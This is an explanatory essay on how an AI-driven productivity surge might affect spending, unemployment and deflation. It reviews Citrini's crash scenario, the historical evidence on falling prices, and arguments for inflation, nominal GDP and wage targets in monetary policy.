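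In Citrini's scenario, by mid-2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent, the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 per cent and the labour share is 46 per cent, down from 56 in 2024. Consumption falls faster than employment because the layoffs hit high earners, and the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending. Those who lose their jobs draw on savings at first, so the damage is not visible for two or three quarters. Citrini argues that rate cuts could ease the financial crisis but not the job losses, since AI would still be far cheaper than the people it replaced.

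The S&P 500 fell 1 per cent on 23 February, the first trading day after the memo appeared. The Edge Singapore reported that shares in DoorDash and American Express, two of the companies that suffer in the memo's scenario, fell more than 6.5 per cent. New tariffs also contributed to the market's fall, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026), and IBM's 13 per cent drop came as Anthropic promoted an AI tool for updating old IBM software.

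Many economists replied that the story leaves out where the money goes. Basil Halperin told the Mercatus Center that he doubted it because total income equals total output and someone has to receive it. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, adds that owners spend part of their income and save the rest, which finances investment. The trading firm Citadel Securities argued that a collapse would require wages to vanish and owners to spend none of their profits, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The firm also expected mass automation to raise the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks.

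These replies refute Citrini's idea of "ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but never circulates. They don't rule out a slump, because income equals output even in a recession. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, income and output both fall to 93, even though workers still receive 57 per cent of income and owners keep spending. Halperin accepts that a central bank could cause high unemployment by keeping interest rates too high during the transition.

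### What a collapse of demand requires

A month before the memo, the economist Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, had worked out what such a collapse would take. In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. Households also spend a basic amount that does not depend on their income. With a labour share of 60 per cent, they spend 62 cents of an extra dollar on average, and output is

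38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

If the labour share collapses to 5 per cent, average spending drops to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise the basic amount, but only from 38 to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to

40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) = 52

With these numbers, output would start to shrink once the labour share fell below about 57 per cent. But the example leaves out investment, which could absorb the owners' savings. Owners spend 70 cents less of each dollar than workers do, so a 10-point fall in the labour share leaves a gap of 7 per cent of output for investment to fill. That is several times current AI investment in the United States. Imas calculates that if the labour share fell to 5 per cent, investment would have to rise from 15 to over 50 per cent of output.

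For demand to collapse and stay low, all of the following have to be true:

- Income moves from people who spend most of it to people who save much of it.
- Owners do not find enough new things to buy, even as prices fall.
- Firms do not invest the extra savings, even at very low interest rates.
- The central bank cuts rates too little or reaches the zero lower bound.
- The government does not give households enough support to replace their lost wages.

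Imas thinks it unlikely that such extreme conditions would all occur at once. People have repeatedly found new things to want, such as air conditioning and foreign travel, and governments would come under pressure to act long before output halved. In 2026 firms are investing heavily, and the Fed can cut interest rates by almost 4 percentage points. A total collapse is therefore improbable, but a milder shortfall in spending is quite possible.

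History also suggests that wages can lag for a long time without demand collapsing. This happened in Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when output per head grew while wages stagnated, a period economists call Engels' pause. Most workers waited decades for their share of the gains.

Faster growth makes a falling labour share less painful for workers as a group. The table assumes that the labour share falls from 60 to 50 per cent over ten years and that workers spend all their income.

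| Real growth a year | Yearly growth in workers' total income | Yearly growth needed in owners' consumption and investment | Labour share after ten years that would leave workers' total income unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 49% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 45% |
| 6% | 4.1% | 8.4% | 34% |
| 30% | 28% | 33% | 0.4% |

At 2 per cent growth, workers gain almost nothing in ten years. At 30 per cent they become far richer, but only if owners and firms raise their spending by a third every year. If they don't, the economy will not grow at 30 per cent, however capable its machines are. (Workers' total income can also rise while many people lose their jobs.)

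### Which unemployment lower rates can cure

Rate cuts reduce unemployment when firms would hire more people if they had more customers, but they do little for people whose skills employers no longer need. Fed governor Lisa Cook fears that the central bank may be unable to reduce unemployment caused by AI without adding to inflation, according to Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed*.

Job vacancies help to show whether unemployment comes from weak demand or from a mismatch between workers and jobs. If unemployment rises from 4 to 6 per cent and vacancies fall across the economy, weak demand is the likely cause. If vacancies stay high, the unemployed probably lack the right skills or live in the wrong places. But vacancies would also fall if AI took over so much work that firms needed fewer people everywhere, so the central bank has to look at inflation too. If inflation is low and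 falling in most industries, it can cut rates with little risk. If prices are rising quickly outside the industries that are losing jobs, cuts will mostly add to inflation.

Interest rate cuts can delay recovery by keeping people in occupations that are permanently shrinking. Brault and colleagues find this risk under automation, where workers eventually have to move to other sectors. Under augmentation, the AI sector needs as many workers in the long run as before, so supporting their jobs does not delay recovery.

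So far, AI seems to have slowed hiring more than it has caused layoffs. Aldasoro and colleagues found that by late 2025 US employment had grown about 0.8 percentage points less in the sectors most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. From 2023 to 2025, unemployment rose by 0.75 percentage points in the countries best prepared for AI and stayed flat in the others. Employers and job seekers in the best-prepared countries also seem to be having more trouble finding each other.

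This evidence is suggestive at best. The study measured a sector's exposure by its share of data scientists, and the countries best prepared for AI differ from the rest in many other ways. Citadel also pointed out that job postings for software engineers were 11 per cent higher in early 2026 than a year earlier, although software is among the industries most exposed to AI. With US unemployment at about 4 per cent and inflation well above target, the Fed has little reason to cut rates just to help workers exposed to AI.

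### What governments can add

Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies, in which the government pays part of each worker's wage. A subsidy reduces inflation by lowering firms' costs and supports spending by raising workers' incomes. In their example, a subsidy of 5 per cent of wages would raise workers' share of output from 57 per cent back to 60 per cent (57 ÷ 0.95 = 60). It would cost 3 per cent of output, or about $840 billion a year in the United States, using Albrecht's figure of $28 trillion for US output. A subsidy that large would lower prices by more than automation raised them in the first year, so the government should probably phase it in.

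The model makes subsidies look easier than they are because it assumes that the government can tax owners without discouraging investment, and that the subsidy is too small to stop firms automating. When the economy is already at full employment, the subsidy raises consumption, so the central bank has to raise interest rates and firms invest less. In a slump, the subsidy encourages investment by giving firms more customers.

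Cuts in labour taxes have the same effects in the model and are simpler to introduce, since most governments already tax wages. However, they reduce revenue when falling wages may already be shrinking it. In the Citrini scenario, US federal receipts are 12 per cent below forecast by early 2028 because the government relies heavily on taxing work.

Cash transfers reach people without jobs, whom wage subsidies help only if someone hires them. Transfers raise spending but do not lower firms' costs, so they suit a slump with low inflation better than the early, inflationary stage of automation. Imas prefers a public fund that owns shares and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does with its oil wealth. He would not let people sell their stakes, so that anyone who lost their wages would still have capital. He argues that the fund would discourage investment less than a tax on AI companies. However,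 the government would still have to raise the money to buy the shares, and the fund might take decades to grow large enough to replace wages.

Wage subsidies or labour tax cuts, together with help for people changing occupation, seem the best early complement to monetary policy when a central bank may face both inflation and job losses. Transfers become more important if firms no longer need many workers.

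A central bank cannot order any of these measures. It can change interest rates, buy bonds and lend to banks, but elected governments decide whom to tax, whom to support and who owns a share of the profits from AI. Halperin concludes that monetary policy can avoid making the transition worse but cannot solve the problem of distribution. A central bank can still help the government decide by publishing estimates of how far cutting interest rates could reduce unemployment without pushing inflation above target, so that the government knows how much of the problem it has to deal with itself.

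## Judging from the record when falling prices do harm

If a central bank keeps spending growing at 4 per cent a year while output grows at 6 per cent, prices will fall by about 2 per cent a year. Whether it should prevent this by making spending grow faster depends on how much harm the deflation would cause.

Theory alone does not show whether falling prices do more harm than good. *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015) explains that falling prices raise the real value of debts and cause unemployment if employers cannot cut money wages. Shoppers may also wait for lower prices, and the central bank may reach the zero lower bound on interest rates. But lower prices also let people buy more with their wages and savings. Economists often call deflation "good" when it comes from growing supply, "bad" when it comes with a recession, and "ugly" when prices, debts and banks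 collapse together.

Most of the evidence is old. In the countries that Borio and colleagues studied, consumer prices fell in 44 per cent of years between 1870 and 1913 but in only 5 per cent of years after 1946.

### The deflation of 1873–96

Britain, Germany and the United States spent most of this period on the gold standard, under which a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. The amount of gold limited how much money banks could issue, and so limited spending. The gold standard also tied national price levels together. If British goods became expensive, Britain imported more and paid in gold, which left less money at home and brought British prices back down. The United States had stopped exchanging its paper "greenbacks" for gold during the Civil War and did not resume until 1879. *Greenback Resumption and Silver Risk* (1992) analyses this episode.

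*Deflation and Monetary Policy in a Historical Perspective* (Bordo and Filardo, 2004) reports that prices fell by about 2 per cent a year in many countries while output grew by 2 to 3 per cent. Over 23 years, those rates lower prices by 37 per cent and raise output by about 76 per cent. They imply that total spending grew by only about half a per cent a year.

From 1880, prices fell more in the United States than in Britain or Germany, and output grew faster in the United States and Germany than in Britain. Prices did not fall steadily in any of the three countries. Borio and colleagues date the peaks in consumer prices to 1873 and 1892 in Britain, 1874, 1881 and 1891 in Germany, and 1882 and 1891 in the United States.

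Several recessions interrupted the growth, and the worst lasted from 1890 to 1896. It began when Argentina defaulted on its debts, which nearly ruined the London bank Barings and set off banking crises in Europe and the Americas. Another wave of panics started in the United States in 1893 and spread to Italy and to Australia, where house prices had peaked in 1891. Deflation may have made these crises worse, but a foreign default and a property bust could have caused them whatever the inflation rate.

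Falling prices helped lenders and raised the real wages of workers who kept their jobs, but they hurt borrowers. After ten years of 2 per cent deflation, a farmer had to sell 22 per cent more produce to repay the same loan. Many US farmers also believed that crop prices were falling faster than the prices of the goods they bought, according to NBER's *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004). Their anger strengthened the movement to add silver to the money supply.

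Workers complained too, although they were better off. US money wages rose in the 1870s and fell in the 1880s. Real wages rose in both decades, but there was more labour unrest in the 1880s. People seem to mind a pay cut even when prices fall by more, so a central bank that allows deflation has good reason to keep money wages growing.

### Productivity or scarce gold

Rising productivity and a shortage of gold both pushed prices down. Railways spread across the world and new machinery cut the cost of making goods. Gold production was flat from 1870 to 1890, just as Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and the Scandinavian countries joined the gold standard and needed gold reserves.

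Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish (2004), in *Good versus Bad Deflation*, tried to separate the two effects using annual data on prices, output and money in Britain, Germany and the United States. Their statistical model divides unexpected changes into three kinds according to their lasting effects:

- A supply shock can change output permanently, but not prices.
- A demand shock changes neither permanently.
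- A money shock can change both.

They then calculated how prices and output would have moved if only one kind of shock had occurred. In all three countries, money shocks accounted for nearly all the movement in prices. Supply shocks accounted for nearly all the movement in output in Britain and Germany and most of it in the United States. They concluded that scarce money lowered prices but did little damage to output, and that the deflation was "primarily good".

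The first assumption makes this split less convincing. It relies on the idea that if one country becomes more productive and its prices fall, its exports rise, gold flows in and prices recover. But gold cannot flow into every country at once. If productivity rises everywhere, world prices stay lower, and the model would count the fall as a money shock. Supply shocks were correlated across the three countries. The estimates for the deflation years alone also use only 42 observations. Money shocks affected output in the short run, and the same team's later paper, *Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold*, found both good and bad deflation in the United States. Bordo and Redish, in *Is Deflation depressing?*, found that money shocks had a larger effect on output in Canada.

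Simple arithmetic supports a more modest conclusion, that the deflation required both rising productivity and scarce gold. Output grew 2.5 per cent a year and spending 0.5 per cent, so prices fell 2 per cent a year. Prices would have been stable if gold had been plentiful enough for spending to grow 2.5 per cent, and would have risen slightly if output had not grown.

### Whether deflation goes with depression

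Kehoe and Atkeson (2004), in *Deflation and Depression*, compared inflation and growth in 17 countries over more than a century. They averaged both over five-year periods, counting a period as a deflation if average inflation was negative and as a depression if average growth was negative. A Mises Daily article of the same title, published by an institute that promotes free-market economics, reports their figures. Outside 1929–34, there was no depression in 65 of the 73 deflations and no deflation in 21 of the 29 depressions. In 1929–34, all 16 countries with data had deflation and 8 of them had a depression.

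They also estimated how much growth changed with inflation. In 1929–34, each extra percentage point of deflation was associated with 0.4 points less growth a year, though with so few countries this could be chance. In all other periods the figure was 0.04 points. These estimates use five-year averages, which can hide a short, deep slump such as that of 1920–21, and they don't account for anything else that affects growth.

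Fitting a straight line to inflation and growth may also be misleading, because very high inflation harms growth and including it can hide any harm from deflation. Benhabib (2006), in *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link*, therefore allowed for growth to rise with inflation up to a moderate rate and fall beyond it. Dorval and Smith (2013), in *Interwar Inflation, Unexpected Inflation, and Output Growth*, report that this approach finds a positive link at low rates. In their own study of more than twenty countries between the wars, falling wholesale prices were associated with larger changes in output than rising prices were. They found little evidence that only unexpected deflation mattered, so a central bank should not assume that expected deflation is harmless.

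Borio and colleagues used the largest sample, 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. The table gives average annual growth in output per head.

| Period | Years of falling prices | Years of rising prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1920–28 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 1929–38 | −0.8% | 3.5% |
| 1947–2013 | 3.2% | 2.7% |

They then asked whether the harm might come from falling asset prices, which often accompany deflation. For 33 of the economies, they compared growth in the five years after a peak in consumer prices, house prices or share prices with growth in the five years before. When they considered all three together, total growth over five years was about 11 percentage points lower after a peak in house prices and 9 points lower after a peak in share prices. After a peak in consumer prices it was about 1 point higher, but this was not statistically different from zero. The slump after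 a house price peak was deeper when private credit had risen far above its trend.

The difference is probably that a fall in consumer prices shifts wealth from borrowers to lenders, while a fall in house prices makes owners poorer without directly giving anyone else an equal gain. Losses from falling asset prices can also be much larger. In the crisis of 2008, US homes lost about $9.1 trillion in value and shares $11.3 trillion. By comparison, Borio and colleagues calculate that three years of 1 per cent deflation would have added about $1.1 trillion to the real burden of US debts.

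These are correlations, and a coming recession can itself lower house prices. Still, they suggest that a central bank facing mild deflation should watch property prices more closely than the consumer price index.

### The collapse of 1929–33

Between 1929 and 1933, US output fell by almost a third and consumer prices by almost a quarter. Unemployment rose from 3 to 25 per cent. Hourly pay in manufacturing fell by about a fifth, less than prices did, so workers became slightly more expensive for firms that were losing customers. Most economists blame tight US monetary policy.

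The next table uses Bordo and Filardo's annual rates, with the midpoint of their range for growth in the first row. The last column combines output and prices to estimate growth in spending.

| Episode | Output | Prices | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many countries, 1873–96 | 2.5% | −2% | about 0.5% |
| United States, 1929–33 | −7.6% | −6.8% | about −14% |
| Canada, 1929–33 | −8.4% | −6.2% | about −14% |
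| Germany, 1929–33 | −2.7% | −5.7% | about −8% |
| France, 1929–33 | −2.2% | −4.4% | about −6% |
| Britain, 1929–33 | −1.0% | −3.8% | about −5% |

Prices fell almost as fast in Germany as in Canada, but output fell three times as fast in Canada, so the damage depends on more than the rate of deflation. The Cleveland Fed's *Perils of Price Deflations* (2001) used the Great Depression to estimate how much deflation reduces output, and concluded that mild deflation is unlikely to be a problem.

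### Japan after 1990

Japan had the opposite combination, mild deflation and weak growth. Share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s after a credit boom, leaving banks with heavy losses. Consumer prices started to fall only in 1998, and by 2012 they were just 4 per cent lower, a fall of about 0.3 per cent a year.

The timing suggests that deflation was not the main cause of Japan's economic weakness. Output per head grew 6 per cent in total from 1991 to 2000, mostly before prices began to fall, compared with 26 per cent in the United States. From 2000 to 2013, when prices were falling most of the time, it grew 10 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent in the United States. Borio and colleagues add that output per person of working age grew faster in Japan than in the United States in those years. That measure overstates Japan's performance, because it includes the output of people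 over 64 but leaves them out of the population that output is divided by.

Mild deflation may not have caused Japan's slump, but it made recovery harder in a way that growth figures can miss. With prices falling and interest rates already near zero, the Bank of Japan could do little to encourage spending.

### Objections to the benign view

Only four of the lasting deflations that Borio and colleagues identify came after the Second World War: two in Japan, one in China and one in Hong Kong. With so few cases, a study could easily miss real harm. Eichengreen, Park and Shin make this point in *Deflation in Asia* (2016) and repeat the analysis with producer prices, which are more complete for the 19th century. They find more signs of damage, including outside the 1930s.

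The old consumer price data are poor. Kaufmann's 2016 draft of *Is Deflation Costly After All?* explains that one widely used US index relies partly on what farmers in Vermont paid in shops, and that historians filled in a decade of missing rents by drawing a straight line. Errors like these can hide the harm from deflation. Suppose output really grows 1 per cent in years of falling prices and 5 per cent in years of rising prices. If a quarter of the years in each group belong in the other, the measured averages become 2 and 4 per cent, and the measured difference is half the real one.

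A second error works in the same direction. An index that wrongly shows falling prices also overstates output growth, so the period of supposed deflation looks more prosperous than it was.

To reduce both errors, Kaufmann (2020), in *Is Deflation Costly After All?*, combined two price indices and used US industrial production, which can be measured without adjusting for prices. Its growth was 2.1 percentage points lower in deflation years before the correction and 4.5 points lower after it. Allowing for errors that affect both indices in the same years raised the difference to 7.6 points. This seriously weakens the claim that 19th-century deflation was harmless. But it does not show that productivity-led deflation is harmful, because the deflation years, which made up nearly half the century in the US, include many recessions in which weak demand lowered both prices and output.

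Wages may also have been more flexible then. Bordo and colleagues think that before 1914 a fall in spending mostly lowered prices and pay, whereas in the 1930s it destroyed jobs. Modern employers avoid pay cuts, although Bordo and Filardo cite evidence that cuts became more common in Japan and Hong Kong as people got used to deflation. This objection matters less if AI raises productivity while spending keeps growing, because average pay can then rise even as prices fall. It still applies to occupations where AI reduces demand for workers.

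Public and private debts are much larger today. Borio and colleagues found no clear sign that high debt made falling consumer prices more harmful, but they warn that their data on historical debt are limited. The danger of debt deflation, in which falling prices increase the real burden of debt and force sales and defaults that lower prices further, could therefore be greater than their results suggest.

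Governments in the 1880s also had few pensions or benefits to pay. Today many such payments are fixed in money terms, and others, such as US Social Security, rise with consumer prices but do not fall with them. Each year of 2 per cent deflation therefore increases what these payments can buy by about 2 per cent. A government can afford this if total spending in the economy, and with it tax revenue, grows 4 per cent a year. If total spending grew only half a per cent a year, as in 1873–96, an ageing country would soon have to cut pensions or raise taxes.

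### A checklist for falling prices

While prices are falling, a central bank can ask whether four other things are still growing.

| Is it still growing? | If it is | If it is not | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | Prices are falling because supply is growing | Weak demand is at least part of the cause, as in 1929–33 | A few large buyers, such as data-centre builders, can hide weakness elsewhere |
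| Nominal wages | Workers can keep up with fixed debts | Employers may dismiss people, and unrest becomes more likely | The average rises when low-paid workers lose their jobs |
| Property prices | Homes and offices still cover the loans secured on them | Owners cut their spending and banks lose money | Prices also rise in a bubble, as in Japan before 1991 |
| Bank credit | Banks are able and willing to lend | Banks may be short of capital, or borrowers in trouble | Very fast growth makes a later property bust worse |

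Falling total spending is the clearest reason to cut rates, because it leaves firms and households together with less money coming in to pay wages and debts. Falling property prices are a reason to check the banks quickly, even if spending is still growing. If all four are growing moderately, the record gives little reason to fight deflation of 1 or 2 per cent a year.

### From 2 per cent deflation to 20 per cent

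The 6 per cent growth case, with prices falling about 2 per cent a year, is within the range of past experience, since lasting deflations under the gold standard averaged 2.5 per cent a year. The 30 per cent case is outside that range. If spending grows 4 per cent, prices fall 20 per cent a year, so in about 15 months they would fall as much as US prices did in the four years from 1929 to 1933.

Extrapolating from the historical statistics to much faster deflation can give misleadingly precise answers. Mises Daily takes Kehoe and Atkeson's estimate for all periods, 0.08 points of growth lost for each point of deflation, and calculates that 30 per cent deflation would only slow an economy's growth from 3 to 0.6 per cent. The estimate is not a reliable guide to deflation of 30 per cent because it comes from much milder deflations.

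Some problems that hardly matter when prices fall by 2 per cent a year become serious at 20 per cent. A shop that takes three months to sell its stock loses about 0.5 per cent of the selling price at the lower rate and 5.4 per cent at the higher one. If machines get cheaper as fast as other goods, a $100,000 machine can be replaced after five years for about $90,000 at the lower rate and $33,000 at the higher one. With prices falling by 20 per cent a year, banks could no longer safely make long loans against equipment.

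The zero lower bound could be the biggest obstacle. The next table shows the policy rate that would be neutral if spending grew 4 per cent a year. One column assumes the natural rate is 1 per cent at 2 per cent growth and rises by one percentage point for each extra point of growth. The other assumes it stays at 1 per cent, perhaps because households fear for their jobs.

| Real growth a year | Inflation | Neutral policy rate if the natural rate rises with growth | Neutral policy rate if the natural rate stays at 1% |
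|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 3% | about 1% | 3% | 2% |
| 6% | about −2% | 3% | −1% |
| 30% | about −20% | 3% | −19% |

When prices fall 20 per cent a year, cash gains 25 per cent in purchasing power. If new investments earn 29 per cent after inflation, people still have a reason to invest. If they earn 1 per cent, people will hold cash instead, and the central bank will not be able to keep spending growth at 4 per cent.

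## Choosing what to hold steady: prices, wages or total spending

History suggests that an economy can cope with prices that fall by 1 or 2 per cent a year as long as spending keeps growing, but that doesn't mean a central bank should let them fall. When productivity jumps, either prices have to fall or money wages have to rise faster, and the bank's target determines which. The best target depends on whether prices, wages or debts are hardest to change.

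### The case for targeting inflation

In the standard New Keynesian model, each firm has a fixed chance of being able to change its price in any month, regardless of how much it wants to. Economists call this Calvo pricing. When prices are generally rising, firms that have been able to raise theirs charge more than identical firms that have not. Customers then buy too much from the firms with out-of-date prices, which wastes resources. With no inflation, firms have no reason to change their prices, so the waste disappears.

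The case is less obvious when one firm becomes more productive, because its price should fall relative to other firms' prices. In the model, the harm from a wrong price grows faster than the error, so many slightly wrong prices do less damage than a few very wrong ones. The central bank should therefore spread the adjustment by keeping the average price steady.

Suppose that one firm in 100 should become 10 per cent cheaper than the rest, and that the harm grows with the square of each price change. If that firm cuts its price by the full 10 per cent, the harm is 10² = 100. If it cuts its price by 9.9 per cent and the other 99 firms raise theirs by 0.1 per cent, the harm is 9.9² + 99 × 0.1² = 99. Spreading the change reduces the harm by only 1 per cent in this case, but would halve it if 50 of the firms should become cheaper.

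This theory supports zero inflation. Central banks aim for about 2 per cent for more practical reasons:

- **Room to cut rates.** If the natural rate is 1 per cent, the neutral policy rate is 3 per cent with 2 per cent inflation and only 1 per cent with none.
- **Reluctance to cut pay.** When inflation is 2 per cent, an employer can lower real pay by 2 per cent by freezing wages. David Beckworth told the Mercatus Center podcast that his former university colleagues put up with years without a rise but would have been "up in arms" over a pay cut.
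- **Steady expectations.** Wage bargains and loan contracts are easier to write when everyone expects the same inflation rate. A central bank that keeps excusing departures from its target may lose that advantage.

### Selgin's productivity norm

The economist George Selgin set out the opposite view in his 1997 book *Less Than Zero*. Under his productivity norm, the central bank keeps total spending steady, so prices fall when productivity rises and rise when supply shrinks. As elsiejang1 summarises the argument, a central bank that stops prices from falling has to create extra money, which enters the economy through credit markets and pushes interest rates below their natural level. Firms then start projects that would be unprofitable at the natural rate.

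*Facts, Fears, and Functionality of NGDP Level Targeting* (Beckworth, 2019) provides some evidence for this. It reports a study in which Beckworth, Selgin and Berrak Bahadir estimated how the Fed responded to jumps in TFP between 1954 and 2008. Inflation typically fell and the Fed cut its policy rate, although faster productivity growth should have raised the natural rate for a while. Output then rose above potential. These are average responses from a small statistical model, so they don't show that the Fed would repeat the mistake in a surge that everyone expected.

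### When changing a price has a fixed cost

Selgin also argued that stable spending saves firms the trouble of changing their prices. *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs* (Caratelli and Halperin, 2025) turns this idea into a mathematical model. Firms in the model can change a price whenever they like, but each change has a fixed cost. This is called a menu cost, after the expense of reprinting a restaurant's menus, and it also includes the time managers spend deciding what to charge.

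A firm's ideal price in the model is proportional to the wage divided by the firm's productivity, and the central bank controls the wage through the money supply. Suppose again that there are 100 firms and that one becomes 10 per cent more productive:

1. Its price should fall by about 9 per cent relative to the others (1 ÷ 1.10 = 0.91).
2. If the central bank holds wages steady, costs at the other 99 firms do not change. One firm cuts its price, and the average price falls by about 0.1 per cent.
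3. If the bank holds the average price steady, it has to push wages up by about 0.1 per cent. The other 99 firms then have to raise their prices slightly while the productive firm cuts its own, so there are 100 price changes.

Both policies produce the right relative prices, but the second costs 100 times as much. (In practice, few firms would change their prices by only 0.1 per cent. The example is more realistic if each "firm" is a large industry.) When the productivity gain is small enough, no firm should change its price, because the benefit would be less than the menu cost.

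Menu costs are larger than the name suggests. Researchers timed workers replacing price labels at five US supermarket chains and put the cost at 0.7 per cent of revenue. A study of one manufacturer counted more kinds of cost and found a total of 1.2 per cent. Caratelli and Halperin fitted a larger, six-sector version of their model to US data. In that model, switching from an inflation target to a target for nominal wages was worth as much to households as a permanent 0.32 per cent rise in consumption. That gain is real but too small to justify much disruption.

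The argument also depends on how many firms become more productive. The next table extends the example to larger numbers of firms, each of which becomes 10 per cent more productive.

| Firms that gain, out of 100 | Price changes if wages stay steady | Price changes if the average price stays steady | Price changes if all wages rise 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
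| 70 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If 70 firms gain, the cheapest policy is to let wages rise by 10 per cent. The 70 can then leave their prices alone while the other 30 raise theirs, which causes some inflation. If all 100 gain equally, relative prices don't need to change, and the best policy is to keep prices stable and let wages rise. Nakov and Thomas, in *Optimal Monetary Policy with State-Dependent Pricing*, also found that zero inflation can be the best response to economy-wide shocks even when changing prices is costly.

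The menu-cost argument for falling prices is therefore strongest early in an AI boom, when productivity rises much more in a few industries than in the rest. Software and legal advice may become cheap long before building or childcare does. If AI and robots eventually raised productivity at a similar rate in every industry, the argument would favour stable prices instead.

Economists still disagree about which model describes firms better. Halperin points to the economist Alberto Cavallo's data on online prices, which fit the menu-cost model well, and to the pandemic, when a large shock led firms to change prices more often. He accepts that a firm that checks its competitors' prices only every six months would behave more like one in the Calvo model. Electronic shelf labels and AI agents that shop for people could also make the question less important, because changing a price might then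 cost almost nothing.

### Debts and wages fixed in money

Even if firms could change prices easily, most existing loans would still require fixed money payments. Koenig (2024), in *Financial Stability and Nominal GDP Targeting*, argues that this is a reason to keep total spending stable, because borrowers with fixed payments take more than their share of the gain or loss when output turns out higher or lower than expected. A central bank that keeps total spending on its expected path makes prices move in the opposite direction to output, which spreads the gain or loss evenly between borrowers and lenders.

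For example, suppose a borrower and a lender each expect to earn 50, and the borrower owes the lender 20. After repayment, the borrower expects to have 30 to spend and the lender 70. The table shows what each can buy if output is 10 per cent higher or lower than expected and both incomes change in proportion.

| | Borrower | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 30 | 70 |
| Output 10% higher, prices as expected | 35 (+17%) | 75 (+7%) |
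| Output 10% higher, spending as expected | 33 (+10%) | 77 (+10%) |
| Output 10% lower, prices as expected | 25 (−17%) | 65 (−7%) |
| Output 10% lower, spending as expected | 27 (−10%) | 63 (−10%) |

If total spending turns out as expected, the loan works like a share in the economy. Borrowers give up part of their gain in a boom in return for protection in a slump, when they are most likely to default. James Bullard, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, supports nominal GDP targeting for similar reasons. He and his co-authors have extended the argument to models in which people borrow and save over their lifetimes.

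The economist Kevin Sheedy compared this benefit with the harm from distorted prices. In his main example, the central bank should put 89 per cent of the weight on sharing risk between borrowers and lenders and 11 per cent on avoiding inflation. These weights depend on how much debt there is and how strongly people dislike risk. In his model, ignoring debt does little harm on average but a great deal when a large shock hits. He also found that prices should usually fall by less than output rises. A central bank could, for example, give output half as much weight as prices and set its target so that 2 per cent growth still came with 2 per cent inflation. Growth of 6 per cent would then come with stable prices, whereas a plain spending target would produce 2 per cent deflation.

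Koenig's own research found that US loan delinquencies rose when spending growth fell short of forecasts, and that surprises in inflation had no separate effect. This supports the idea that debtors' ability to repay depends more on their money incomes than on prices. However, a common cause, such as a banking crisis, could also raise delinquencies and reduce spending at the same time.

The argument depends on borrowers' incomes growing with everyone else's, which may not happen if AI replaces these workers. Suppose that output is 10 per cent higher than expected but the borrower's share of income falls from a half to a quarter. With stable prices, the borrower earns 27.5 and has 7.5 left after paying the debt of 20. With stable spending, the borrower earns 25 and has 5 left, which buys as much as 5.5 would have at the expected prices. Falling prices therefore hurt indebted workers whose incomes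 fall because of AI, and the government would need to help them in some other way.

Another reason to let prices move is that wages adjust slowly. *Inherited Wage Dispersion and Optimal Discretion in a Dual-Rigidity TANK Model* (2026) cites a well-known result from Erceg and colleagues (2000) that when both wages and prices adjust slowly, holding inflation perfectly steady is generally not the best policy. Keeping wage growth steady also matters, and prices then have to adjust more.

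Halperin calls nominal GDP targeting "eclectically optimal" because it is close to optimal in models based on menu costs, sticky wages, fixed debts or poor information. Sumner (2026), in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, values it for the same reason, since nobody knows which of these problems is most serious. But the optimal policy differs slightly between models, and Halperin says that no one has compared them directly. None of the models was built for explosive growth. In March 2026 Halperin said he hoped to release a paper called "Optimal Monetary Policy for the Singularity" that summer, but it does not seem to have appeared yet.

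### Five regimes in the four growth cases

A central bank can choose between several targets, or a country can use money that no central bank controls:

- An inflation target of 2 per cent ignores past misses.
- A price-level target aims at a path for prices that rises 2 per cent a year, so the bank has to make up for past misses.
- A nominal GDP target keeps total spending growing, here at 4 per cent a year.
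- A nominal wage target keeps average hourly pay growing, also at 4 per cent here.
- Money of fixed supply leaves spending to whatever people do with the existing stock. Bitcoin has a cap on the number of coins, and the supply of gold grows slowly.

(A country can also fix its exchange rate, which ties its monetary policy to another country's.)

The table assumes that hours worked and the labour share stay constant, that people expect the growth, and that the bank hits its target every year. As before, the natural rate is 1 per cent at 2 per cent growth and rises one for one with growth. In the last row, the money supply does not grow and money changes hands at a steady pace. Each cell gives inflation, wage growth and the neutral policy rate, in that order.

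| Regime | 2% growth | 3% growth | 6% growth | 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation target | 2%, 4%, 3% | 2%, 5%, 4% | 2%, 8%, 7% | 2%, 33%, 32% |
| Price-level target | 2%, 4%, 3% | 2%, 5%, 4% | 2%, 8%, 7% | 2%, 33%, 32% |
| Nominal GDP target | 2%, 4%, 3% | 1%, 4%, 3% | −2%, 4%, 3% | −20%, 4%, 3% |
| Nominal wage target | 2%, 4%, 3% | 1%, 4%, 3% | −2%, 4%, 3% | −20%, 4%, 3% |
| Fixed money supply | −2%, 0%, −1% | −3%, 0%, −1% | −6%, 0%, −1% | −23%, 0%, −1% |

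(The 32 per cent policy rate includes compounding: 1.29 × 1.02 = 1.32. Simply adding the natural rate and inflation gives 31.)

Real pay grows at the same rate under every regime. A nominal GDP target leaves employers as much room as they have now to lower an occupation's relative pay without cutting money wages, because average pay still grows 4 per cent a year. A worker whose pay is frozen for a year therefore falls about 4 per cent behind the average.

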